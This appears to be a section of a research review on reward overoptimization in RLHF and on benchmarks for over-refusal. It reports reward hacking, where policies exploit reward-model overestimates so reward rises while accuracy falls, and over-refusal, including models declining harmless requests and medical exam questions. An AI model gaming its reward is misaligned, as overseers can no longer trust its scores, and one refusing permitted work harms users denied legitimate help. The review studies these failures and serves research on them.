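*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of models' error their disagreement can reveal in principle. The study used pretrained language models predicting the next token, not reward models. Pooling several models' predictions gives a lower loss than the average of their individual losses, and with the right kind of pooling, the reduction exactly equals a measure of how much the models disagree. The rest of the avoidable loss remains after pooling and includes the errors they share.

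In groups of models that differed only in their random seed, disagreement accounted for about 5% to 15% of the avoidable loss. For models in one family, the share rose from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion, but at every size most of the error did not show up as disagreement. These percentages depend on an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, which nobody knows exactly.

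Disagreement shrank slowly as models grew, in proportion to N^−γ for N parameters, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making a model ten times larger would therefore reduce disagreement by 17% to 37%. The rest of the error fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total. If reward models behave the same way, disagreement would capture a somewhat larger share of the error in ensembles of larger models, though a penalty with a fixed λ would subtract less from each score.

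The same study also quantifies what Gleave and Irving had suspected about a common origin. The researchers let small models share the first part of their training and then continue separately. If models share a fraction f of their training, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

0.857 · f^0.445

Models that share half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models would, and models that share nine tenths disagree about 82% less. Training only low-rank adapters after the split reduced the remaining disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Reward models fine-tuned from one language model share all of its pretraining, so they resemble models that split late in training, although they then learn a new task.

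When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training term that rewarded diversity among the reward models, disagreement rose, but the individual models got worse, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Zhai and colleagues had reported a small gain in accuracy from diversifying reward-model adapters, so this result may not hold for every kind of ensemble.

Even when disagreement is small, it can still serve as a warning sign and help rank replies. The models disagreed more about chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs than about ordinary web text, so unfamiliar material does tend to increase disagreement. In the larger public models, disagreement also identified the contexts with the most avoidable error better than a single model's own uncertainty did. Disagreement is a less reliable warning when a policy is being trained, however, because training favors replies that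 the whole ensemble scores highly, including those that every member overrates.

### Taking the worst case over the whole policy

Researchers have responded to these problems in two ways. One is to measure uncertainty without an ensemble and penalize it less harshly. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that penalizing every reply for its own uncertainty is too pessimistic and can keep training from finding a good policy.

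Their method, AdvPO, uses a single reward model. Like the method of Zhu and colleagues, it takes the worst case once for the whole policy, over all final-layer weights within a certain distance of the learned ones. It also measures the policy against reference replies, such as answers that annotators preferred. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's replies minus that of the reference replies, and let w be the learned weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy maximizes

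w·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The matrix M summarizes the features of the replies in the preference data, and b sets the degree of caution. The penalty is small if the policy differs from the reference only in ways that the data cover well.

Suppose a policy gives two replies equally often, with features (2, 1) and (2, −1), and that M is the identity matrix and b is 1. Penalizing each reply separately gives an average penalty of √5, or about 2.24. Penalizing the policy as a whole uses the average of the two vectors, (2, 0), and gives a penalty of 2. Measured relative to reference replies whose features average (1, 0), that penalty falls to 1. The second feature doesn't affect the penalty on the whole policy because an error in its weight would overrate one reply and underrate the other by the same amount. Letting these errors cancel is reasonable if only the policy's average quality matters, but it doesn't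 help the user who receives the overrated reply.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on human preferences about assistant replies and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table shows AdvPO's results on 200 assistant prompts and 100 summaries.

| AdvPO's opponent | Assistant: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
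|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference replies | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each reply | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models, penalty on each reply | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference replies | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

In the third row, AdvPO had reference replies and the method that penalizes each reply did not, so the result is not clear evidence that penalizing each reply is too pessimistic. Reference replies made a large difference on summaries. Giving them to ordinary PPO cut AdvPO's lead from 57 percentage points to 16, and with only 100 prompts, a 16-point lead could arise by chance about one time in eight. A fair test would compare AdvPO without reference replies to the penalty on each reply, but the results table doesn't include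 that comparison.

The per-reply penalty, using the same uncertainty estimate, also beat ordinary PPO, by 50% to 30% on summaries and by 33.5% to 27.0% on assistant replies, with the rest ties. Penalizing uncertainty in individual replies can evidently help when the uncertainty estimate is good enough.

AdvPO's uncertainty estimate has an advantage in catching shared errors because it grows as a reply's features move away from the training data, whether or not several models would agree about the reply. In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. On summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with that gap.

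However, AdvPO allows for errors only in the final layer's weights. If the features do not distinguish a true statement from a plausible falsehood, no choice of weights will. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for what pretraining left out of the features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to the last layer as a limitation. Their comparisons measure overall quality, so they do not show whether AdvPO would have stopped the lists, the copying or the loss of numbers.

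### Training the reward model against its own overestimates

The other response is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then fine-tune it against best-of-n, a method they call PET. At each step, a fixed policy writes a set of replies to a prompt, and the current reward model picks its favorite. Training then lowers that reply's score relative to a reference reply, while keeping the reward model's predictions close to the annotators' choices. The reward model minimizes

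[average score of the best-of-n winner − average score of a reference reply] + β · (prediction error on the preference data)

A larger β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty here, makes the reward model less pessimistic. PET lowers high scores that aren't needed to fit the preference data. Developers can then train a policy on the finished reward model in the usual way.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts with 1-billion-parameter models. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged whether each policy's summary was better than one written by a person. The starting policy's summary was judged better 25.6% of the time.

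| Reward model used in PPO | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the PET model did well despite moving very far from its starting point. This is strong evidence that PET removed overestimates that PPO would otherwise have exploited. The evidence that pessimism produces better summaries is weaker, because ordinary PPO with a KL penalty came within 0.6 percentage points of the PET policy. In direct comparisons, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 61.6% of the time against best-of-n and four other training methods.

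Adding the KL penalty to PET lowered the win rate by almost five points. The two safeguards overlap, and together they seem to have constrained the policy more than necessary. PET also raised the win rate of best-of-n from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples, but by only 2.6 points with 128.

PET could in principle correct errors that a whole ensemble shares, because it does not rely on disagreement between the models. For example, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so a reward model could stop favoring them without predicting the annotators' choices less accurately. Length would be harder to correct, because preferred summaries were slightly longer and giving some credit for length improves the predictions. PET may also lower the score of an excellent reply if the preference data contain nothing like it, since the procedure doesn't check whether a reply deserved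 its high score.

The theory behind PET does not establish whether it avoids errors that all reward models share. It guarantees that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, but it assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters matches the true reward exactly. A reward model that scores only factual consistency fails this condition if users also want informative summaries. The win rates do not establish it either, because a judge that favors long or formulaic summaries would count a shared error as an improvement. Testing PET on shared errors would require measuring length, copying and lost detail directly, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for ensembles.

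## Tests on tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can measure true quality on mathematics problems with known answers without relying on a second neural network. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, so a reward model's bias toward long or confident prose can't affect the measurement. Grading also takes very little compute, so researchers can grade hundreds of replies to each question.

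In most of these experiments, a reward model still selects the replies or trains the policy, and researchers use the correct answers only to evaluate the result. Developers who have the answers can train on them directly, so the questions of practical interest are those without known answers. The results apply to those questions only if reward models make similar errors on both kinds.

Such tasks also miss many of the ways caution might make a model less helpful. The questions are harmless, a refusal is scored as a wrong answer, and a correct answer gets full marks even if it is dull. Accuracy scores can be used to test whether caution prevents reward hacking and whether it makes a model less competent, but not whether the model has become bland or has started evading sensitive subjects.

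### When more samples make answers worse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often best-of-n lowers accuracy on such tasks. They start from a formula for the winning reply:

accuracy with n samples = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here u is a reply's rank among all replies to the same question, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the share of replies at that rank that are correct. Half of the winners come from the top 1.1% of scores with 64 samples, and from the top 0.14% with 512. Extra samples can therefore reduce accuracy only if replies with the highest scores are correct less often than replies ranked somewhat lower.

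Whether this happens depends on the reward model's errors. If they are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad replies, more samples never hurt. But if errors are larger for bad replies, best-of-n can do worse than a random choice. Suppose correct replies are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for correct replies and 2 for wrong ones. A wrong reply is then about 2,000 times as likely as a correct one to score above 3. A penalty for uncertainty could fix this if developers can estimate which replies have the larger errors.

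In mathematics, the researchers found no such problem under normal conditions. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each question in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems. None of the four reward models caused a statistically reliable drop in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. One caused a drop of six percentage points on MATH-500 when given only the answer, but removing the question also changed the input format, which may have caused the drop.

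Gui and colleagues then analyzed public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 replies to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving short programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of replies were correct less often than average. Best-of-32 was clearly harmful in four of these, with accuracy 6 to 17 percentage points lower than with the best smaller sample. In three of the four, picking one program at random worked best. One of those three reward models had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can also fail this way.

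Drawing fewer samples is a simple alternative to a penalty. The researchers used half of each dataset to choose a limit on the number of samples and the other half to test it. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by only 0.9 points across all 65, because most had no problem to fix. Choosing the limit requires some questions with known answers.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

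Yu, Wu and Block report much steeper declines in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them mainly with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other reward models, which had 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Weaker reward models and larger samples may explain the difference from Gui and colleagues' results.

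The method that Yu, Wu and Block propose needs only one reward model. They take the features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers, and train a small network to predict them. Its training data are answers that the Llama model itself wrote to GSM8K training questions. The network should predict the features of typical answers well and those of unusual answers badly, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then uses

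score = reward − λ · prediction error

The idea reverses "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. The table shows accuracy at each method's best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
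| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. The paper's headline improvement of 15.5% compares the combined method's peak with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. If both use 512 samples, the gain is still large, at 9.6 percentage points.

The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the other two columns test whether the penalty works on unfamiliar material. BigBench-Hard includes difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The penalty reduced the damage there too, but at n = 512 the combined method was less accurate on both MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard than the reward model alone at its best n. Anyone who knew the best n would therefore have gotten better accuracy by drawing fewer samples without the penalty.

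### Why familiar answers won

The penalty alone did best on the two harder sets, although it ignores the reward and picks the answer whose features the small network predicts best. On BigBench-Hard, choosing among 512 answers this way gave 22.1% accuracy, while the reward model peaked at 17.3%. The experiments included n = 1, where every method returns the same single sample, so a random answer's accuracy can't have been much above 17.3%. The penalty therefore avoided the reward model's mistakes and also picked correct answers more often than random choice would.

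Formatting is part of the explanation. The prompt required the numerical answer at the end, after four hash signs, and the researchers say that many replies to easier problems gave the right answer in the wrong format. The penalty filtered these out. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong calculation without the required ending, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

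Formatting may also explain the reward model's accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard. Many of its questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing would score higher. The grader probably found no usable answer in many of the winning replies. Discarding replies without the required ending and then applying ordinary best-of-n would show how much the penalty contributes beyond checking the format.

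An answer's familiarity to the model can also be a sign that it is correct. If a model usually solves a problem correctly, its typical answers are mostly right, and the most common answer in a large sample is often right for the same reason. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, a typical answer will probably contain that mistake.

The same preference could make responses to open-ended requests bland. Common wording may make a story or a piece of advice worse, though it does not affect whether a sum is correct. The penalty that did best on BigBench-Hard would favor the most predictable story, and these experiments include no measure that would register this as a loss.

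The researchers also varied the weight of the penalty relative to the reward on GSM8K, after putting both on the same scale. A weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and 1 uses only the penalty.

| Weight of penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

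A light penalty barely helped. At the best weight, 0.8, familiarity counted for much more than the reward, so the method chose mainly among typical answers, using the reward model for finer distinctions.

The choice of features also mattered. When the small network learned to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%. Predictors that fit the features most closely did worse than simpler ones, reaching 78.4% to 80.2% at n = 512 compared with 81.3% to 82.2%, apparently because a very good predictor also does well on unusual answers and so no longer flags them.

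Yu, Wu and Block support the method with a proof for a simplified setting in which the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features, and those features never affect true quality. In this setting, an answer can't be better for being unusual, so the theorem leaves out the main potential drawback of caution.

The three researchers consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative, although Block co-wrote both papers. In a comparison on GSM8K, the newer penalty prevented the decline better than the older method, and combining the two was about as stable as using the penalty alone. The newer penalty also measures distance from the starting model's typical answers, but it uses the reward model's features instead of probabilities. It may be better at distinguishing harmless departures from harmful ones, but it works best with most of its weight on familiarity, so it is hardly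 less conservative in spirit.

### Combining several evaluators

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tests the minimum over an ensemble, which none of the results above do. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to select the best of 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K questions. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 questions, the mean for 12 and the best single evaluator for 9.

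A difference of one question is too small to show whether caution helps. The model that wrote the answers had only 360 million parameters and solved about 3% of problems per attempt. For 44 of the 120 questions, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but even the best rules failed to pick a correct answer for about 70% of those 44. All five evaluators may have been poor at recognizing correct solutions, in which case no way of combining their scores would help much.

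Averaging evaluators did not prevent reward hacking during training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. One of the four was the policy itself, and the others came from three different developers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that separate pretraining made ensembles more effective, but it was not enough here. The experiment did not test using the minimum of the four scores as the reward, which might have helped if at least one evaluator had kept giving wrong solutions low scores.

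A worst-case rule is better justified when a single error invalidates the whole answer, as in a mathematical proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) therefore rejects a proof if any check reports an error. Its most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first reported error. With n rounds, this takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 checks per proof.

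Mistaken objections add up under this rule. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding an error, a correct proof has only a 46% chance of passing all 15 checks in a four-round process. Rejecting a correct proof may be acceptable if the model can write another one. The rule is harder to justify for ordinary questions, because an answer can still be helpful when one evaluator objects to it.

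### Blending the minimum with an ordinary reward

Yan and colleagues ran the largest test of training with worst-case rewards. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO on their blend of a nominal reward and the lowest score from a five-headed reward model. They trained each head on a different fifth of the preference data, using a loss that kept the heads' scores in a similar range.

The researchers varied w, the weight on the nominal reward, from 0 (minimum only) to 1 (nominal only). The averages in the table come from the accuracies they published for 15 benchmarks, which include tests of science, arithmetic and common sense.

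| w | Average, 200 steps | Average, 800 steps | GSM8K, 200 steps | GSM8K, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 63.1% | 64.0% | 32.6% | 35.7% |
| 0.2 | 63.1% | 64.0% | 34.0% | 35.7% |
| 0.4 | 63.4% | 64.1% | 33.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.6 | 63.6% | 63.9% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 63.7% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 1 (nominal) | 62.8% | 63.0% | 33.2% | 31.5% |

The starting model had an average accuracy of 62.8% and scored 33.2% on GSM8K. After 800 steps, the policy trained on the nominal reward did worse on GSM8K than the starting model, while the policies with a w of 0.6 or less had improved by at least 2.5 percentage points. Average accuracy differed by only about one point between the nominal reward and the more cautious settings.

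After 800 steps, the pure minimum's average was only a tenth of a point below that of the best blend, although Yan and colleagues had argued that the minimum would be too conservative. The blends had a clearer advantage after 200 steps, when a w of 0.6 had raised the average by 0.8 points, while the pure minimum had raised it by only 0.3 and slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K. A GSM8K score based on about 1,000 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so this drop could easily be chance, as could the order of the four best settings after 800 steps. The gap between 31.5% and 36.4% is harder to attribute to chance, though the researchers report only one result for each setting.

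The early comparison with the nominal reward is also odd because, after 200 steps, the policy trained on that reward had the same published accuracy as the starting model, to four decimal places, on four of the 15 benchmarks. The policy had apparently hardly changed, so its early scores may provide little evidence about ordinary training.

### Scoring too high and scoring too low

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues compared the minimum with the maximum over the heads during 1,000 steps of PPO. The minimum gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks, the maximum on three, and they tied on one. On some tasks, including science questions and physical common sense, policies trained on the minimum improved more slowly at first but then kept improving steadily, while policies trained on the maximum gradually became worse.

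The researchers conclude that scoring replies too high does more harm than scoring them too low, because a policy that misses one good answer can usually find another. This reasoning applies fairly well to mathematics problems, since even a problem with one correct result has many acceptable derivations.

However, low scores are harmless only when they don't change which replies rank highest. Subtracting two points from only the best reply can train the policy to stop producing it. The comparison therefore shows that the minimum ranked replies better than the maximum on most of these tasks, but not that low scores are safe in general.

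The mean is a more relevant alternative to the minimum than the maximum is. In the same experiments, its results fell between those of the other two and also tended to decline after 800 steps. This favors the minimum, whereas the mean usually did better in the comparisons by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Fu and Xue. The difference may be because those studies used language models to judge which replies were better, while Yan and colleagues measured accuracy. A policy trained on the minimum could keep more of its knowledge and still write replies that a judge rates lower.

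The training prompts were also general requests, including many about being helpful and harmless, while the benchmarks mostly test abilities the starting model already had. An objective that changes the model less tends to preserve those abilities. Preservation may explain part of the advantage over the nominal reward, but it isn't the whole explanation, because scores also rose above the starting model's.

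In a further experiment, the researchers replaced every head's score with random noise and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of the random scores, and least with a constant reward, which gives PPO nothing to learn. The minimum of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score, so it pushes the policy less strongly in random directions. The mean of the five would have a standard deviation of only 0.45, so protection against pure noise is a reason to combine several scores but not to choose the minimum over the mean.

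### A claim that conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three settings of its conservatism coefficient β, which controls how strongly training holds a policy to its starting model. They then trained each version further on the mean score of three reward models, using GSM8K questions, and tracked its accuracy. Their measure of hacking is the gap

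reward(t) / |reward(0)| − accuracy(t) / |accuracy(0)|

where t is the training step. Adding up the positive gaps over training gave 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1 and 145.8 for β = 2.379.

Three settings of β are too few for the statistical significance the paper reports. Even if β had no effect, the three results would fall in increasing order one time in six, so no test of their order alone could reach the stated p < 0.05. The researchers give no results from repeated runs, although they recommend at least three runs for such experiments.

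The difference could also have come from either the earlier, offline training or the second stage, because the second stage's penalty for moving away from the starting point is also proportional to β. The penalty's coefficient was nearly eight times as large for the most conservative version as for the least conservative one, before an adjustment for how far each policy had moved.

The measurements give little support to the proposed mechanism. According to Sahoo and colleagues, a high β reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and the narrower policy then exploits the reward models faster. But entropy after the first stage was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and during the second stage it rose slightly for the most conservative version. That version's replies were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' were, although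 the paper concludes that low entropy pushes replies away from that data. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80 at the lowest setting.

The paper states that entropy never rises as β increases, but its proof of this claim in the appendix leads to the conclusion that entropy never falls. A simple example makes the appendix's result plausible. If two replies start out equally likely and differ by one point in reward, the better one ends up with a probability of 96% at β = 0.31 and 60% at β = 2.379, so the policy is more varied at the higher β.

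The measure of hacking may be faulty. At the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because the first evaluation found no correct answers. The researchers add a constant of about 0.0000001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of about −3 million. Under the formula, a negative gap means that accuracy has grown more than the reward relative to their starting values, but the researchers interpret it as the reward overstating performance. The cumulative measure counts negative gaps as zero, so the least conservative version may have received a low hacking total only because it got no answers right in the first evaluation.

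Dividing by the starting reward is also a problem when reward models have no natural zero, because the size of the gap then depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

A policy that has become too narrow might still be a poor starting point for further training, and repeated runs in more settings could test this. The result does not bear directly on WCO, because the conservatism came from staying close to an earlier model, and the second stage maximized the ensemble's mean without penalizing disagreement.

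## How refusals of harmless requests and bland answers are measured

An over-refusal benchmark is a set of harmless requests that a model might misclassify as harmful. Researchers send each request to the model and count the refusals. The count depends on who decides which requests are harmless and on what qualifies as a refusal.

### XSTest and the problem of recognizing a refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, innocent meaning, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others use violent figures of speech, mention crimes in video games, or ask about historical atrocities. The researchers then made 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, they replaced "a Python process" with "a person" in a question about killing, so a model that reacts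 only to the word "kill" will refuse both versions.

For XSTest, two annotators labeled each reply. Any direct attempt to answer counted as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate. A reply that only suggested alternatives counted as a full refusal, and one that mixed refusing and answering counted as a partial refusal. The annotators agreed on at least 93.8% of replies for every model. Since a vague answer also counts as compliance, XSTest cannot detect blandness.

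Labeling replies by hand is slow, so researchers often identify refusals by searching for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When Röttger and colleagues tried this on the safe questions, the search gave one model a refusal rate of 13.2%, compared with 8.4% by hand. One reply it wrongly counted as a refusal began by offering sympathy for a dead hamster. For another model, the search missed many refusals and gave a rate of 48.4% instead of 59.6%.

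Phrase matching suits newer models even less. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), older models refuse in fixed phrases, while newer ones give varied reasons. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared phrase matching with two language model judges. Phrase matching gave one model a refusal rate of 32.8% and another 7.0%, but the judges put them at 20.9% and 11.5%. The first model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while the second refused in conversational language.

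### OR-Bench and its mislabeled requests

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to build a much larger benchmark of 80,000 requests. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five milder ones, and a panel of three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If the panel voted a request unsafe, another model answered it, and the request could still enter the benchmark if the panel judged the answer safe. The benchmark also has 600 harmful requests and a hard subset of about 1,300 supposedly safe requests that at least three leading models had refused.

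In a comparison with expert labels, the panel wrongly accepted 16% of harmful requests. Cui and colleagues estimate that only 1.8% of accepted requests are harmful, assuming that 10% of requests were harmful before the vote. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,450 requests, more than the whole hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so choosing the requests they refuse most often also raises the share that were wrongly accepted as harmless.

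Human ratings suggest that OR-Bench's hard subset does contain harmful requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, asked 20 volunteers to rate a tenth of the subset, and the majority considered about half of those requests toxic. One of these requests asked how to express controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". The volunteers were closely divided on many others, so no labeling method could have matched everyone's judgment. On average, 53% of the votes on a request from the hard subset were "toxic", compared with 17% for XSTest's safe questions. In a check of 300 prompts, *DDOR* (2026) found that OR-Bench's filter accepted 28% of the harmful ones.

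A high refusal rate on the hard subset may therefore partly reflect good judgment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reduces this problem by using 962 OR-Bench requests that remained after manual filtering.

### Do the benchmarks still separate models?

In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from three developers on several benchmarks, with one reply per request. The table shows the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six models on requests that the benchmarks' creators considered harmless.

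| Benchmark | Requests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

On XSTest, the models range from one refusal to seven. Reliably distinguishing a 2% refusal rate from a 4% rate would take about 1,100 requests per model, so XSTest can now detect only large increases in over-refusal. FalseReject still separates the models clearly, but because its refusal rates are high, it is worth checking whether people agree that its requests are harmless.

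These rates exclude requests that a developer's separate filter blocked before or during the reply. For one model, the filter blocked 17.4% of the hard subset and the model refused another 6.2%. Blocks and refusals both inconvenience users, but only the model's refusals can show the effect of a training objective.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest from ten question types to twelve, for a total of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and adds a separate set of multi-turn conversations. Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to find requests that models wrongly refuse. Ten models refused an average of 63.6% of the resulting 1,855 requests. This figure does not estimate how often models refuse ordinary users, because the search selected requests that caused refusals.

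Models can also refuse ordinary test questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, report that the model refused 17.4% of one set of medical exam questions. Its accuracy was 79.7% with refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered, so an accuracy score that counts refusals as errors could understate a model's medical knowledge.

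Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently.

### Two kinds of error

A model that answers everything has a perfect over-refusal score. Consider two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
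|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 2% | 6% |
| Answers harmful requests | 90% | 5% |

Model A hardly distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones, even though it looks better on the first row. If its developers made it refuse at random until it answered only 5% of harmful requests, it would also refuse about 95% of harmless ones. Model B answers the same 5% of harmful requests while refusing only 6% of harmless ones.

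Youden's J is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It is 0.08 for Model A and 0.89 for Model B. J barely changes if a cautious objective makes a policy refuse more of both kinds of request, but it rises if the policy gets better at telling them apart. J gives both errors equal weight, though one may do more harm than the other.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applied J to protein-design requests. It used 47 groups of three requests that shared a task but differed in whether the target protein was benign, borderline or potentially dangerous. Among 19 models, the one with the highest J ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

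Researchers disagree about how closely the two errors are linked. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing safe requests and refusing toxic ones, and concluded that for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal. Harmful requests mislabeled as safe probably inflate this figure, because a model that is good at refusing harmful requests will refuse those too.

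*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. But this result depends on one model that refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. The published rates for the other 20 give a correlation of about −0.40, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. Some models had low rates of both errors, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable. The study doesn't show what would happen if developers changed only the training objective.

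Harmful compliance is also harder to judge than over-refusal. Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. The over-refusal rates the two judges measured correlated at 0.99, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. The judges disagreed mostly about replies with disclaimers or indirect help.

### Partial help, and help after an explanation

Many replies fall between refusing and answering. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer, through hedged or incomplete help, to a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests. Such a scale can detect changes that a yes-or-no label misses. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped with potentially dangerous proteins.

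Replies that redirect the user are especially hard to classify. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automated classifier counted replies as engagement when they directed users to support services without providing what they had asked for. A reply telling someone to ask a pharmacist about two medicines could also pass as an answer, though an XSTest annotator would probably call it a refusal.

A first refusal also matters less if the user can easily correct it. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested 14 models on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then explains that the question is for a marketing course. For each request, the researchers made a checklist of safe information that would serve the user's purpose, with 18 items on average. They simulated 5,970 conversations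 and measured how much of the checklist each model covered.

| Condition | Checklist covered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Original request only | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| Request with its purpose stated | 25.2% to 72.1% |
| Conversation that clarifies the purpose | 37.0% to 75.2% |
| Conversation that does not | 15.3% to 49.6% |

In 13 of the 14 models, clarifying the purpose during a conversation produced more useful information than stating it at the start. That comparison favors conversations, because an item counted if any of the several replies covered it. In the fairer comparison in the last two rows, follow-ups that clarified the purpose raised coverage by 24 to 51 percentage points over the first reply, while other follow-ups raised it by 5 to 20. Complaining about a refusal without explaining it lowered the usefulness of the next reply.

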